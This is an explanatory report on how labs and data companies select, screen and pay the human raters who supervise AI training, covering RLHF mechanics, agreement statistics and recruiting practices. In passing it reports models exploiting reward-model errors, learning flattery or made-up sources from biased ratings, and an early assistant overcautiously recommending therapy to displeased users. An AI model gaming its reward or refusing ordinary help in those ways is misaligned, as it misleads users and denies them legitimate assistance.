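# How the people who supervise AI training are selected and vetted

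## Who are the people who supervise AI training?

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learns to predict the next word in a large amount of text. At this stage, it may ignore instructions, invent facts or produce abuse. Developers therefore add a second phase, called post-training, in which they train the model toward answers that people judge to be good.

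Most of the people who do the judging are raters (also called annotators, labelers or AI trainers), not the engineers who build the model. Raters are paid to judge, compare or write model outputs. Crowd raters come from general online pools and have no credentials in the subject. Expert raters, such as physicians or programmers, are chosen for their training or experience. Many raters of both kinds work through data companies, which recruit and manage them and sell their work to AI laboratories.

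Little is public about the people who supervise AI training. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper on disagreement among annotators, cites an analysis which found that after 2022 the makers of major models virtually stopped reporting their raters' backgrounds or training. So one of the more useful accounts of the whole process is still OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. In that paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues reported hiring about 40 contractors, whom they chose partly by a screening test.

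### The jobs

In a preference comparison, a rater reads two or more answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Laboratories rely on these comparisons because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one, a point central to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. People still have to write some answers, though. OpenAI's contractors wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the company trained its model to imitate them before any comparisons began.

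A newer job is writing rubrics, which are lists of criteria for grading answers to a particular prompt. According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026), an AI judge turns a rubric into a training signal by scoring the answer on each criterion, multiplying each score by a weight and adding up the results. Rubric writers therefore influence answers they will never read. One rubric in Lambert's textbook is for a prompt asking for five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibit. Its first item, a hard rule, requires exactly five artifacts, while a softer one later in the list asks for engaging language.

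Other raters label harm. Ouyang and colleagues had raters mark whether an output denigrated a protected class, contained sexual or violent content, or would be inappropriate coming from a customer assistant. Raters also grade finished models, by scoring answers on a scale or by choosing between the outputs of two systems. Red-teamers try to make a model fail or misbehave, for instance by coaxing dangerous instructions out of it, so that developers can find and fix the failure. One person may do several of these jobs. At OpenAI, the same team of 40 wrote example answers, ranked outputs for training and carried out the main evaluations.

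### From one comparison to a trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey written for statisticians, describes a real comparison from PRISM, a public dataset of people's judgments of AI answers. The model is asked whether it knows who the South African president is. One answer is just the name Jacob Zuma. The other names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions can change, and suggests checking a recent source. The rater preferred the second answer.

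Raters typically see the two answers above a scale. Lambert describes a five-point version that runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better", and an eight-point version, used in Anthropic's early work, that allows no tie. Before training the reward model, developers usually reduce the rating to a choice of A or B, which discards the strength of the preference. The ratings never recorded the reason for the preference, which may have been the correct name, the full sentence or the note of caution. The preferred answer may still be wrong, since both answers can be.

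The next step is to fit a reward model to many thousands of such choices. This is usually a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it outputs a single number for any pair of prompt and answer. The standard assumption, known as the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, ties those numbers to the raters' choices:

probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If two answers have equal scores, a rater has a 50% probability of choosing either one. A lead of one point raises the probability for the higher-scoring answer to 73%, and a lead of two raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Adding ten points to every answer's score would not change these probabilities, so a score has meaning only in comparison with other scores.

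The next stage runs without the raters. The language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point, because it can otherwise drift toward answers that exploit the reward model's errors. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train directly on the raters' comparisons, a method called direct preference optimization. In both methods, the comparisons determine which kinds of answers the model learns to favor.

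The InstructGPT figures give an idea of how much influence contractors' rankings can have. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers per prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairwise comparisons. Their rankings covered about 33,000 prompts. The final stage of training used another 31,000 prompts and no human labels, and after that the model answered whatever its users asked. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the procedure fits the model to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their own contractors and researchers. They also tested the model on raters whose judgments had not been used in training, and these raters liked its answers about as much as the original raters did. This is somewhat reassuring, but the new raters came from the same vendors.

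Lambert lists several biases that appear in preference data, including a taste for long answers, certain formatting and flattery. If most raters in a pool share one of these tastes, the reward model will also score answers higher for matching it.

### What AI raters now do

Much of this work no longer needs a person. In mathematics or programming, a computer can often check the answer. Elsewhere, developers can give a language model the rater's instructions and have it choose the better response. This is attractive because AI labels cost less than human ones. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) put the cost of a preference label at 6 cents from an AI and 67 cents from a human. According to Lambert, by 2026 a human judgment cost a dollar or more, sometimes over ten dollars, while an AI judgment cost less than a cent.

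How far AI has replaced people depends on the task. According to Lambert, models have largely replaced people in writing example answers, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems. In evaluation, AI judges do much of the scoring, while people still create the tests and decide the correct answers. AI's role in preference comparisons is less clear. Academic studies find that AI labels do about as well as human ones, but the leading laboratories treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage, and nobody outside them knows what mix of human and AI labels was used to train the latest models.

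An experiment from November 2026 shows why a small developer would start with AI labels. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) trained three open models on human or synthetic (AI-made) preference data bought with equal budgets. They priced a human example at $1.30 and a synthetic one at one to two cents, so $1,000 bought 769 human examples or, for the helpfulness task, nearly 100,000 synthetic ones. The synthetic data did as well or better at every matched budget. Human data overtook it only at $13,000, and then only on helpfulness for two of the three models.

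I would not read this as a verdict on human raters in general, a cautious reader might say, and the design supports the caution.

An AI judge scored the results and may have favoured models trained on AI preferences. The human examples came from older public datasets, one much worse than another. Spending more than a few hundred dollars on synthetic data brought no further improvement, while models trained on the better human data kept improving as the budget grew.

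Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is noisy but has little bias, while AI preference data has little noise but more bias. Different people make different mistakes, which partly cancel out, whereas an AI rater tends to repeat the same mistake on every item. The rule somewhat overstates the advantage of human data, since it holds only if the people don't all share the same bias.

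People also decide what the AI raters look for. In constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic introduced, people write one document of principles, and a model uses a principle to choose between two answers. Its choices replace thousands of human comparisons in training. Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, after seeking comments from outside experts and earlier Claude models. Claude uses the document to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses.

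Writing criteria for individual prompts has proved harder to hand over to AI. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,147 pairs of answers, favouring difficult cases such as those where the worse answer was longer or better formatted. AI judges chose between the answers using rubrics written either by themselves or by people. GPT-5.1 matched the human preference 55% of the time with its own rubrics, little better than chance, and 83% with human ones. On safety prompts, accuracy was roughly 25 to 39% with AI-written rubrics and about 90% with human ones. One prompt asked for code to convert every possible database query from one language to another, which is not feasible. The human rubric required the answer to acknowledge this, but the AI rubric asked for particular software libraries, and the AI judge rejected the honest answer. These pairs are much harder than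 everyday prompts, so the figures exaggerate how often AI-written rubrics would mislead in ordinary use.

Three months later, *Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) nearly closed the gap. Its system extracted reusable criteria from about 36,600 preference pairs, so nobody had to write a rubric for each prompt. It reached 82.8% on the same benchmark, against 83.1% with human rubrics, though it still trailed on safety by 83.8 to 92.5. But the preference pairs came from human raters, so people were still supplying the standard.

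That dependence is partly a matter of definition. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines bias in an AI rater as any departure from the pattern of human preferences, so measuring it requires some human labels. Repeating the AI's judgment can't replace those labels, because a model can be consistently wrong. When Banerjee and colleagues asked their labelling model for 32 verdicts on each helpfulness pair, 92% of the verdicts matched the majority for that pair, which shows that the model was consistent but not that it was right. Checking the separate model that scored their results also required people, and two of the researchers labelled a small sample of 50 comparisons per task by hand.

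### Measuring agreement

These checks usually produce an agreement rate, the share of items on which two raters, or a rater and a reference answer, give the same label. OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Whether that is good depends on how often they would have agreed by chance. Two people guessing between two answers would agree about half the time.

Chance-corrected agreement takes luck out. The best-known version for two raters is Cohen's kappa:

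kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two raters each call 90% of items harmless. By chance, they would both say "harmless" on 81% of items (0.9 × 0.9) and both say "harmful" on 1% (0.1 × 0.1), for a total of 82%. If they actually agree on 88%, kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or only 0.33. Out of 100 items, each rater flagged ten as harmful, but they had only four of those in common. Most of their agreement comes from the 84 easy items that neither flagged, and they disagreed on 12 of the 16 that at least one of them flagged.

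Percent agreement and kappa can rank two pairs of raters in opposite orders. In the helpfulness task of Banerjee and colleagues, the two human raters agreed on 80% of items, with a kappa of 0.58. Two AI judges agreed on 84% of a much larger set, with a kappa of 0.44. These figures imply that chance agreement was about 52% for the people and about 71% for the AI judges.

Two related statistics cover cases that Cohen's kappa does not. Krippendorff's alpha makes a similar correction for chance agreement, but it can be used with any number of raters, with missing labels, and with ordered or numerical scales. The intraclass correlation estimates how much of the variation in numerical scores comes from real differences between the items rather than from the raters.

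None of these numbers measures whether the raters are right, since two people with the same blind spot can agree on a wrong answer. Low agreement is also ambiguous. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Position*, draw on survey research to distinguish labelling tasks that ask for a fact, such as whether a photo contains a bicycle, from those that ask for an opinion, such as which answer is most helpful. Disagreement about the bicycle means that someone made a mistake, but raters who disagree about helpfulness may want different things. A laboratory can therefore raise its agreement rate by finding more careful raters or more similar ones, and the rate alone doesn't show which it has done. That depends on whom the laboratory recruits, how it tests them, whom it removes, and how it combines the answers of those who remain.

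## What are raters selected for?

Suppose a rater marks an answer as harmful and the researchers who wrote the instructions think it is fine. Whether the rater has made a mistake depends on what the laboratory hired the rater to do. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three possible jobs, under the names extension, evidence and authority. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for training a model on people's preference comparisons.)

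In the extension model, raters stand in for the designers, who don't have time to judge every case themselves. A good rater gives the answer the designers would have given, and the designers can overrule labels they disagree with.

When a rater's judgment serves as evidence, it gives the designers a reason to change their minds. If the judgment concerns a fact, such as whether a chatbot has quoted the right dose of a medicine, the rater needs some relevant knowledge. If it concerns what a community thinks, such as whether people find a joke offensive, a rater can help by being a good judge of other people's reactions or, as in an opinion poll, just by belonging to a representative sample.

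When raters have authority, their decision binds the designers because of who the raters are, whether or not it persuades anyone. If a representative panel votes 55 to 45 that a chatbot should not joke about religion, designers who accept the panel's authority stop the jokes. If they instead treated the vote as evidence, they would learn that the public is divided and would still have to decide what to do.

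Coyne accepts that no single contractor paid to compare chatbot answers has authority. A group of them might acquire it if they are a random or representative selection of the public and the company has agreed to be bound by the group's decisions. Governments do something similar when they set up an independent agency and then do not interfere with its decisions.

### What each job requires

| Job | Whom to select | How to check the work | How to combine answers |
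|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designers would | Designers' own answers; agreement between raters | One verdict per item |
| Evidence about facts | People who know the subject | Agreement between raters | Usually one verdict per item |
| Evidence about opinions | A representative sample, or good judges of public opinion | Neither of these checks | Keep the percentages |
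| Authority | A random, representative group | Neither of these checks | Whatever procedure is fair, with majority rule as the starting point |

A gold question, an item with an answer fixed in advance, shows whether a rater agrees with whoever fixed the answer. If the designers fixed it, a high score means the rater thinks like them, which is what extension requires. Checking whether raters agree with each other also makes sense for extension, and for facts. For opinions and authority, Coyne advises against both checks because a divided public should produce divided raters. But a laboratory still has to catch raters who click at random, even if they are representative of the public. It could do this without penalizing anyone's opinions by checking raters for self-consistency, or by using gold questions on uncontested points such as which language an answer is in.

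The right way to combine answers also depends on the job. If 70 of 100 raters call an answer offensive, a laboratory using extension can treat the other 30 as noise and record "offensive". For questions of fact, Condorcet's jury theorem supports majority verdicts. If three raters are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority is right 78% of the time, and adding similar raters raises that figure. When the laboratory wants to know what the public thinks, the 70–30 split is the result it needs, and a single verdict would discard it. Under authority, majority rule is a reasonable default because people who lose one vote may win the next, but a minority that loses every vote has a better claim to some extra weight.

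Even the wording of a question can affect which job raters do. Coyne's examples include asking which answer best fits company policy, whether most people would find an output offensive, and whether the system should be able to produce it. One person could answer each of these questions differently about the same output.

### OpenAI's screening for InstructGPT

OpenAI found its roughly 40 InstructGPT contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data company. Many of the prompts came from real users and some touched on sensitive subjects, so Ouyang and colleagues wanted raters who were alert to the preferences of different demographic groups and good at spotting potentially harmful outputs. They screened applicants on four criteria.

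Applicants first flagged sensitive text, which OpenAI defined broadly as anything that could provoke strong negative feelings, including sexual, violent, judgmental or political material. The researchers labeled a set of prompts and answers themselves and measured how often each applicant agreed with them. Applicants also ranked several model answers to the same prompt by overall quality, and the researchers compared these rankings with their own. Applicants then wrote replies to a small set of sensitive prompts that called for nuance. The researchers scored each reply from 1 to 7 and averaged the scores.

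Finally, OpenAI asked applicants for which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech. It wanted a team that could together recognize sensitive content in many areas, but reported that for legal reasons it could not hire contractors by demographic criteria. US law restricts hiring by race, sex or religion. The company therefore relied on applicants' own assessments of what they could recognize.

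OpenAI set soft cutoffs for applicants of 75% agreement with the researchers on both flagging and ranking, and a score of 6 out of 7 for the written replies. The cutoffs were soft because the self-assessment had no numerical score and the researchers made the final choice by judgment, working from anonymized records. For comparison, researchers in an earlier project on summarizing text agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, although the tasks were not the same.

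Three of the four criteria measured applicants against the researchers' own judgment. Coyne quotes the InstructGPT paper as acknowledging that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". The researchers also wrote the instructions and settled edge cases in a shared chat room. The raters were an extension of the researchers' judgment, so OpenAI could tell them to put helpfulness to the user first while collecting training data, then truthfulness and harmlessness first for the final evaluations. A pollster who changed the question between two surveys could not compare the results, but a company using raters to apply its own priorities can revise those priorities and expect the raters to follow.

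### Anthropic and DeepMind in 2022

Anthropic started from nearly the opposite idea and, for the most part, let raters decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how raters held open-ended conversations with a model and chose between two replies at each turn. In one version of the task they picked the more helpful reply, and in the other they acted as red-teamers and picked the more harmful one.

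Anthropic chose raters by reading what they wrote. It opened the task to US workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, who held the site's "Masters" qualification. It then looked closely only at the roughly 20 most prolific workers, who had produced about 80% of the data. The researchers judged them on how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, kept the workers they liked and banned a small number whose work was very poor. After similarly light vetting of freelancers on Upwork, they had a regular group of around 30.

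Bai and colleagues based this approach on the conjecture that people who write well and draw a model into interesting discussions are also better judges of its replies. They never tested the conjecture directly. They hoped that data from a varied crowd would provide as much value for the money as a smaller, more heavily checked dataset.

The raters look weak by the measure OpenAI used for its applicants, agreement with researchers. They agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time on a sample of 320 comparisons. But the largest reward model trained on the raters' choices agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the raters did. This would be expected if individual raters' errors partly cancel out in training, and it gives some support for trusting the combined judgments of many raters. However, the sample was small, and the researchers suspected it was unrepresentative.

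Anthropic had also found a problem with filtering raters by agreement. It tried having raters review one another's conversations, and those who most often raised difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores. On a hard topic, the choice between two replies is closer, so reviewers are more likely to disagree. A cutoff like OpenAI's might have removed some of the raters Anthropic most wanted to keep.

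The raters were less reliable on facts. Anthropic did not expect them to check claims thoroughly, and they often preferred replies containing web links that did not work. Their skill at conversation evidently did not always keep them from being fooled by a fluent answer, and a model trained on such choices could learn to make up sources.

DeepMind took a third approach with Sparrow, a chatbot that could search the web. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) breaks good behavior down into 23 short rules, such as not making threats, not offering financial advice and not pretending to have a body. A rater saw one rule, tried to get Sparrow to break it, and then judged whether it had. In a separate task, raters chose the best of several replies.

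DeepMind recruited its raters from an online crowd platform and admitted only native English speakers who lived in the UK and had at least an undergraduate degree. The raters began with five to ten practice tasks written by the researchers, who showed them the correct answer and the reason for it after each one. For the main judging tasks, DeepMind used data only from raters who passed at least 75% of its comprehension checks, which it wrote so that anyone who had understood the task would find the answer clear. OpenAI also set a 75% cutoff, but its applicants had to agree with the researchers on questions where sensible people differ.

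In Sparrow, DeepMind set the standard and the raters reported whether a conversation met it. The rule on financial advice, for example, allows general questions about investment. DeepMind decided to draw the line there after consulting an in-house lawyer, and the practice tasks then taught raters to apply the researchers' reading. Coyne counts Sparrow as an example of evidence because whether a chatbot has broken a rule looks like a matter of fact, but this is only half right, since DeepMind decided what the rule allowed. Raters can coherently report facts against a standard someone else has set, and Coyne allows for this elsewhere by noting that designers may simply want their raters to track some outside standard.

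Even with narrow questions, agreement was low on some of the subtler rules, especially the one against microaggressions (indirect expressions of bias against marginalized groups). On the broader task of picking the best of three replies, raters agreed 67% of the time, about twice the rate expected from guessing, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.44.

### Model reports in 2025 and 2026

All of this concerns models that the laboratories replaced long ago. In 2025, OpenAI said that GPT-5's training data included information that "our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate". It repeated those words in its July 2026 report on GPT-5.6 and in its update that August. Readers can't tell from that phrase who the trainers are, or whether OpenAI still compares applicants' answers with those of its researchers.

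Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 has a section headed "Crowd workers", as does its report on Claude Opus 5 from the same year. The Opus 5 section is less than a page long. In 2022, Bai and colleagues covered the subject in a section and an appendix, which included the selection steps, the disappointing agreement figure and excerpts from the instructions.

### When the jobs get mixed up

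Coyne names three ways a laboratory can go wrong if it has not settled what its raters are for. One is self-defeat, in which one part of the process undermines another. For example, a company might ask raters to report community standards and then dismiss those who disagree with its designers.

Coyne finds mild cases of self-defeat at both OpenAI and Anthropic. In InstructGPT, Coyne's concern is with the test on sensitive speech and the self-assessment, which seem to treat applicants as independent sources on what different groups find offensive. This charge looks too strong, because OpenAI's researchers wanted raters who would notice what the researchers might miss, and hiring for that ability carries out their wishes. The scoring is the real problem, since an applicant who noticed an insult that the researchers had overlooked would have lost a point, just like an applicant who was not paying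 attention. The 75% cutoff allowed for quite a few such cases, so the damage was probably small.

Anthropic's researchers discussed difficult cases with raters every day in a channel on the messaging service Slack. Coyne argues that this diluted the raters' independence, but grants that it may have been necessary. How much it did so depends on what the researchers wrote there. In one message that Anthropic published, they mostly suggested things to try, such as asking the model why it is important to include machine screws when cooking pasta. Suggestions like that widen the range of conversations without telling raters how to judge them. But the researchers also asked raters to count factual inaccuracy as a harm, which set part of the standard for judging.

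Vague instructions cause fragmentation. If raters don't know whose standard to apply, one may follow company policy, another personal conscience and a third a guess about public opinion, and the reward model learns from a mixture of all three. OpenAI told its raters to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". It explained each word at some length, but for borderline cases it asked raters which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant. That encourages raters to apply their personal taste, even though OpenAI had selected them for sharing its researchers' judgment. Coyne suggests that this confusion partly explains why raters so often disagree. The idea is plausible and easy to test by giving matched groups of raters the same items with different instructions, but Coyne reports no such experiment.

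Misattribution occurs when the public account of the process doesn't match the process. A company might announce that experts or ordinary citizens shaped its model's behavior when its own staff picked those people, trained them and corrected their answers. The company then seems less responsible for the model's behavior, even though it has kept control. This is the most serious of the failures for anyone trying to oversee AI development, because it misleads people outside the company, who have no way to check. OpenAI avoided it in 2022 by stating whose preferences the model would reflect. The 2026 reports give readers much less information.

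### Can raters serve both the company and the public?

Coyne's boldest claim is that extension and authority are "flatly inconsistent". Coyne argues that screening raters for agreement, training them on worked examples and overruling them when they stray all destroy the independence that would give a representative group its authority.

Suppose 60% of the public finds a certain kind of joke acceptable, 40% does not, and the designers side with the majority. They recruit a representative group, test everyone on such jokes, and keep only those who agree with the designers' answers. The share of raters who find the jokes acceptable rises from 60% to 100%, and the company can truthfully report that its raters, recruited from a cross-section of the public, saw no problem.

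The claim seems right for a single question, since the designers either may overrule the raters or may not. But training a model involves many questions, and different people can settle them. In Collective Constitutional AI, a variant of Anthropic's constitutional method, a group chosen to be representative picks the principles and an AI applies them. People could apply them instead. A public panel might decide that a chatbot should report election results but never endorse a candidate, and the laboratory could then screen raters for how well they apply the panel's rulings to new cases. Those raters would be extending the public's judgment, not the company's. The two jobs conflict only when the same people are supposed to do both on the same question.

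Such arrangements have weak points. A company that chooses which questions to put to the panel can keep the important ones for itself. Control over membership is also a problem. One of Coyne's examples of authority is jury learning, a 2022 method that models every rater in a dataset individually and lets a developer specify which groups, in what proportions, should determine the result. This gives minority views a way to count, but a jury whose makeup the developer picks does not meet Coyne's own condition that the group be random or representative, so it is unclear why its verdict should bind anyone. Bai and colleagues had made a proposal, which they called speculative, that comes closer to real authority. They suggested that an independent organization, with ethical, legal and cultural expertise and a say for a wider set of stakeholders, could build a dataset of preferences for training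 and testing models.

### The case for company policy

Extension may still be the right choice. If a chatbot gives someone dangerous advice, the public will blame the company that sells it, not a contractor who once compared two answers. It is therefore reasonable for the company to decide how the chatbot behaves and to want raters who follow that decision. Binding the company to its raters' verdicts could leave nobody clearly responsible for the harm, because the company would blame the raters and the raters would blame their instructions. Outsiders can also read a written policy and object to it, which they cannot do with the unspoken tastes of 40 freelancers.

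Coyne accepts much of this. On matters of style, such as whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral, there is no correct answer and the company has a legitimate interest in its product's tone, so extension is appropriate. On other matters, the argument from accountability supports a different approach. A company that will be blamed for a wrong dose of medicine needs raters who know the right dose and will say so when the instructions are mistaken. If it selected raters for agreement with its own researchers, it would lose that warning.

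Political questions are harder because the answers affect many people who never chose the company's policy. Coyne would give the decision to a representative group. The paper's example is whether a model should state who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer. This example is awkward because a panel could vote to have the model withhold a well-documented fact. It would be safer to treat the result as a matter of evidence and ask the panel only how a model should handle contested political topics in general.

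Coyne's main recommendation is to split questions up in this way. A laboratory would use different raters, instructions and checks for style, facts, offensiveness and political controversy. This would cost more, and the laboratory would still have to decide how much each set of judgments should count when they conflict. Anthropic ran into this problem in 2022 with only two sets, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. Early versions of its model became so cautious that they recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. The researchers had largely let raters decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, but to correct this they set the balance between the two themselves, by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

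## How do labs and data companies recruit them?

In 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic each relied on a few dozen regular raters, so their researchers could read each rater's work and judge them individually. By August 2026, one data company, Mercor, was paying 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star. At that scale, researchers no longer meet most of the people whose judgments they use. Recruiters choose these workers, increasingly with help from software.

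### Routes into the work

Some laboratories employ raters directly. Asplund writes in *Jemma White, COO of Prolific, on why humans ensure AI safety* that every leading laboratory has either built its own pool or taken a stake in a supplier, as Meta did with Scale AI. According to White, they still buy from outside because they sometimes want a second opinion on their own raters' work or need a group of people they don't employ. White's company sells this service, so she has an interest in saying so, but her second reason is plausible, since a standing team of programmers and writers is unlikely to include many midwives or Tamil speakers.

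Google gets many of its raters through outsourcing firms. The Guardian reported in September 2025 that pay at one of these firms, GlobalLogic, started at about $16 an hour for generalist raters working on Gemini models and about $21 for "super raters", some of whom had advanced degrees.

Open crowd platforms such as Mechanical Turk, where Anthropic found raters in 2022, let almost anyone sign up. Prolific, which two Oxford PhD students started to find reliable participants for academic studies, is more selective. It now has about 200,000 active participants with detailed profiles, and customers can choose them by credentials, behavior, past performance and, increasingly, personality. According to White, most requests fill in under an hour. Customers can easily get a sample whose profiles resemble the public's, but people who answer surveys for money may differ from the public in ways the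 profiles don't record.

The newest route is the expert marketplace. According to Bloomberg's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025), Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Turing pitch themselves as a kind of Uber for people who can train AI. Several companies in this market began in recruitment. Mercor used to match overseas engineers with technology firms, and Handshake ran a job site for students before it started selling training data. The marketplaces advertise on LinkedIn, pay for referrals and approach people directly. Nieman Lab reports on Carla McCanna, a recent journalism graduate with no experience of data work. A recruiter from Outlier, Scale AI's marketplace, wrote to her through her university's Handshake portal about a role as a "writing expert".

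### From generalists to specialists

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, made the change in direction unusually plain. In September 2025, Business Insider reported that it had laid off about 500 people, roughly a third of its annotation team, and was moving away from generalist "AI tutors". The company said it would expand its team of specialist tutors tenfold.

The journalist Josh Dzieza, who interviewed more than 30 data workers for a 2026 feature in The Verge, traces the shift to worry that progress had stalled. Training on general raters' preferences had produced chatbots that sounded clever but were still too unreliable for much professional work. Programming was the exception, because computers can check code. They can't check a legal memo or a marketing plan in the same way, so AI companies began paying professionals to write rubrics for such work. From the supplier's side, White also saw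 demand move over 12 to 18 months toward linguists, scientists and people with PhDs. She expects demand to shift next toward traits such as calmness and perceptiveness, and Prolific is well placed to sell access to people who have them.

The advertised pay can be very high. In October 2026, PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* found recruiters offering that rate to civil rights attorneys. Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy* put Mercor's total payments at a little over $1.5 million a day in November 2025, and they have since grown to $4 million a day.

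But $4 million shared among 30,000 people is only about $130 each. A lawyer on the top rate would earn that in 20 minutes, while someone on $16 an hour would need a full day. In late 2025, Mercor ended a project in which about 5,000 people tagged Instagram videos for Meta at $21 an hour, then invited them back to do the same job for $16 an hour, 24% less. Longreads, introducing Dzieza's feature, calls the work low-paying, and for those people it was, but the feature also includes a playwright making $10,000 a month.

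Companies still recruit generalists, and they use the word "expert" broadly. Scale AI claims to have more than 700,000 people with at least a college degree, but a degree does not necessarily make someone a specialist. One advertisement that Dzieza found sought experts in the humor of North American teenagers. That may be the right qualification for some tasks, but no diploma certifies it, so recruiters have to find another way to tell who has it.

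### One applicant's route

Dzieza follows a woman he calls Katya, a former freelance journalist who had moved into content marketing and then lost much of that work to AI. On LinkedIn, she saw a company called Crossing Hurdles advertising copywriting work at $45 an hour. The link led to a Mercor page with instructions to turn on her camera and talk to an AI interviewer named Melvin. She thought it was a scam and closed the tab. A few weeks later, still out of work, she received an invitation to apply and accepted.

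micro1's *Sourcing Annotators*, a competitor's account of its own procedure, reports that recruiters search a pool of 50,000 people for matches before advertising a job. New applicants state their country and expected hourly rate, then receive an invitation to an AI interview at a time they choose.

Melvin, a disembodied male voice, asked Katya specific questions about her résumé, which it seemed to have read. At micro1, the software generates different questions for each candidate, starting with theory, and the candidate can ask for clarification or skip a question. This makes it hard for candidates to pass on answers, but it also makes them harder to compare, since one may get an easier interview than another. People applying to be raters then read the instructions for a sample task and complete it, and the software scores the result.

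micro1 records the applicant's webcam and requires a shared screen throughout. Its software combines signs of possible cheating into a proctoring score. If a candidate does well in the interview but gets a low proctoring score, a recruiter watches the recording, and the company says its recruiters never decide on that score alone. Mercor asks only a small percentage of applicants to share their screens, according to The Lowdown Blog's *The Newest Gig Economy* (2026).

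Some weeks after the interview, Katya received an offer by email. She had to sign a contract, agree to a background check and install monitoring software on her computer. micro1 also leaves the background check until a candidate has passed everything else, which makes sense when most applicants will fail. The check may reveal a false identity or a criminal record, but it can't show whether someone will notice a mistake in a chatbot's answer. It also can't guarantee that the person who passed will be the one doing the work.

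The monitoring software records working time. A Mercor spokeswoman said in the article carried by The Lowdown Blog that it also stops contractors from using AI to critique AI, which the company had caught some of them doing. Mercor's workers described to Dzieza a program that tracks everything they do on the computer and can deduct time it classifies as unproductive. If they stop typing for a few minutes, the program displays a message to check whether they are working, so a rater who pauses to think about a hard answer may look idle.

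Katya then joined a Slack channel where hundreds of people were already writing prompts, ideal answers and rubrics. Each task took several hours and went to other workers for review. Managers referred to the customer only as "the client". She enjoyed the work. Two days later Mercor paused the project, and a few days after that canceled it. Her next offer arrived at 6:30 on a Sunday evening, with an onboarding call 45 minutes later.

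### Do AI interviews choose well?

Data companies would have reason to use AI interviewers even if the interviewers chose only moderately well. Each extra interview costs very little, so a company can invite thousands of people for a handful of places. For oversight, it matters whether the people who get through are better than those a human recruiter would have picked from the same applicants.

The largest experiment took place in call-center hiring. For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with a recruitment firm that had received about 70,000 applications for entry-level customer-service jobs in the Philippines. The firm randomly assigned eligible applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human and AI interviewers followed the same guide. Applicants also took a test of language and analytical skills.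 A human recruiter reviewed the interview and the test and made the decision in every case, so the experiment tested only how well AI conducts interviews.

Out of every 1,000 applicants in each group, 97 received an offer after an AI interview and 87 after a human one. The AI group was also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to stay for at least a month, the opposite of what the firm's recruiters had predicted.

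More offers don't necessarily mean better choices, since an interviewer who makes everyone look good would also lead to more offers. Recruiters did give higher interview scores to people the AI had interviewed, mostly by moving them from low to medium. But if the additional hires had been poor, more of them should have dropped out. Instead, among people who accepted an offer, those interviewed by the AI were 6% more likely to start and 6% more likely to last a month. In a revised version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) also found no decline in the productivity of those hired. That result is less certain because the productivity records don't cover everyone, as *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI hiring systems, points out.

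Jabarian and Henkel think the AI did better because it was more consistent and drew out more of what recruiters needed to know. The difference in coverage was small, though, with 42% of AI interviews counted as comprehensive against 39% of human ones. Five percent of applicants ended the call because they didn't want to talk to an AI, and 7% had technical trouble. Recruiters needed about twice as long to review the AI interviews, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. After the study ended, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the recruitment firm. The researchers had registered the experiment in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterward.

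*Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) is a smaller study but much closer to the rating business, because it tested micro1's own AI interviewer. It reports two experiments in hiring for junior technical jobs. Two of its four authors are affiliated with micro1.

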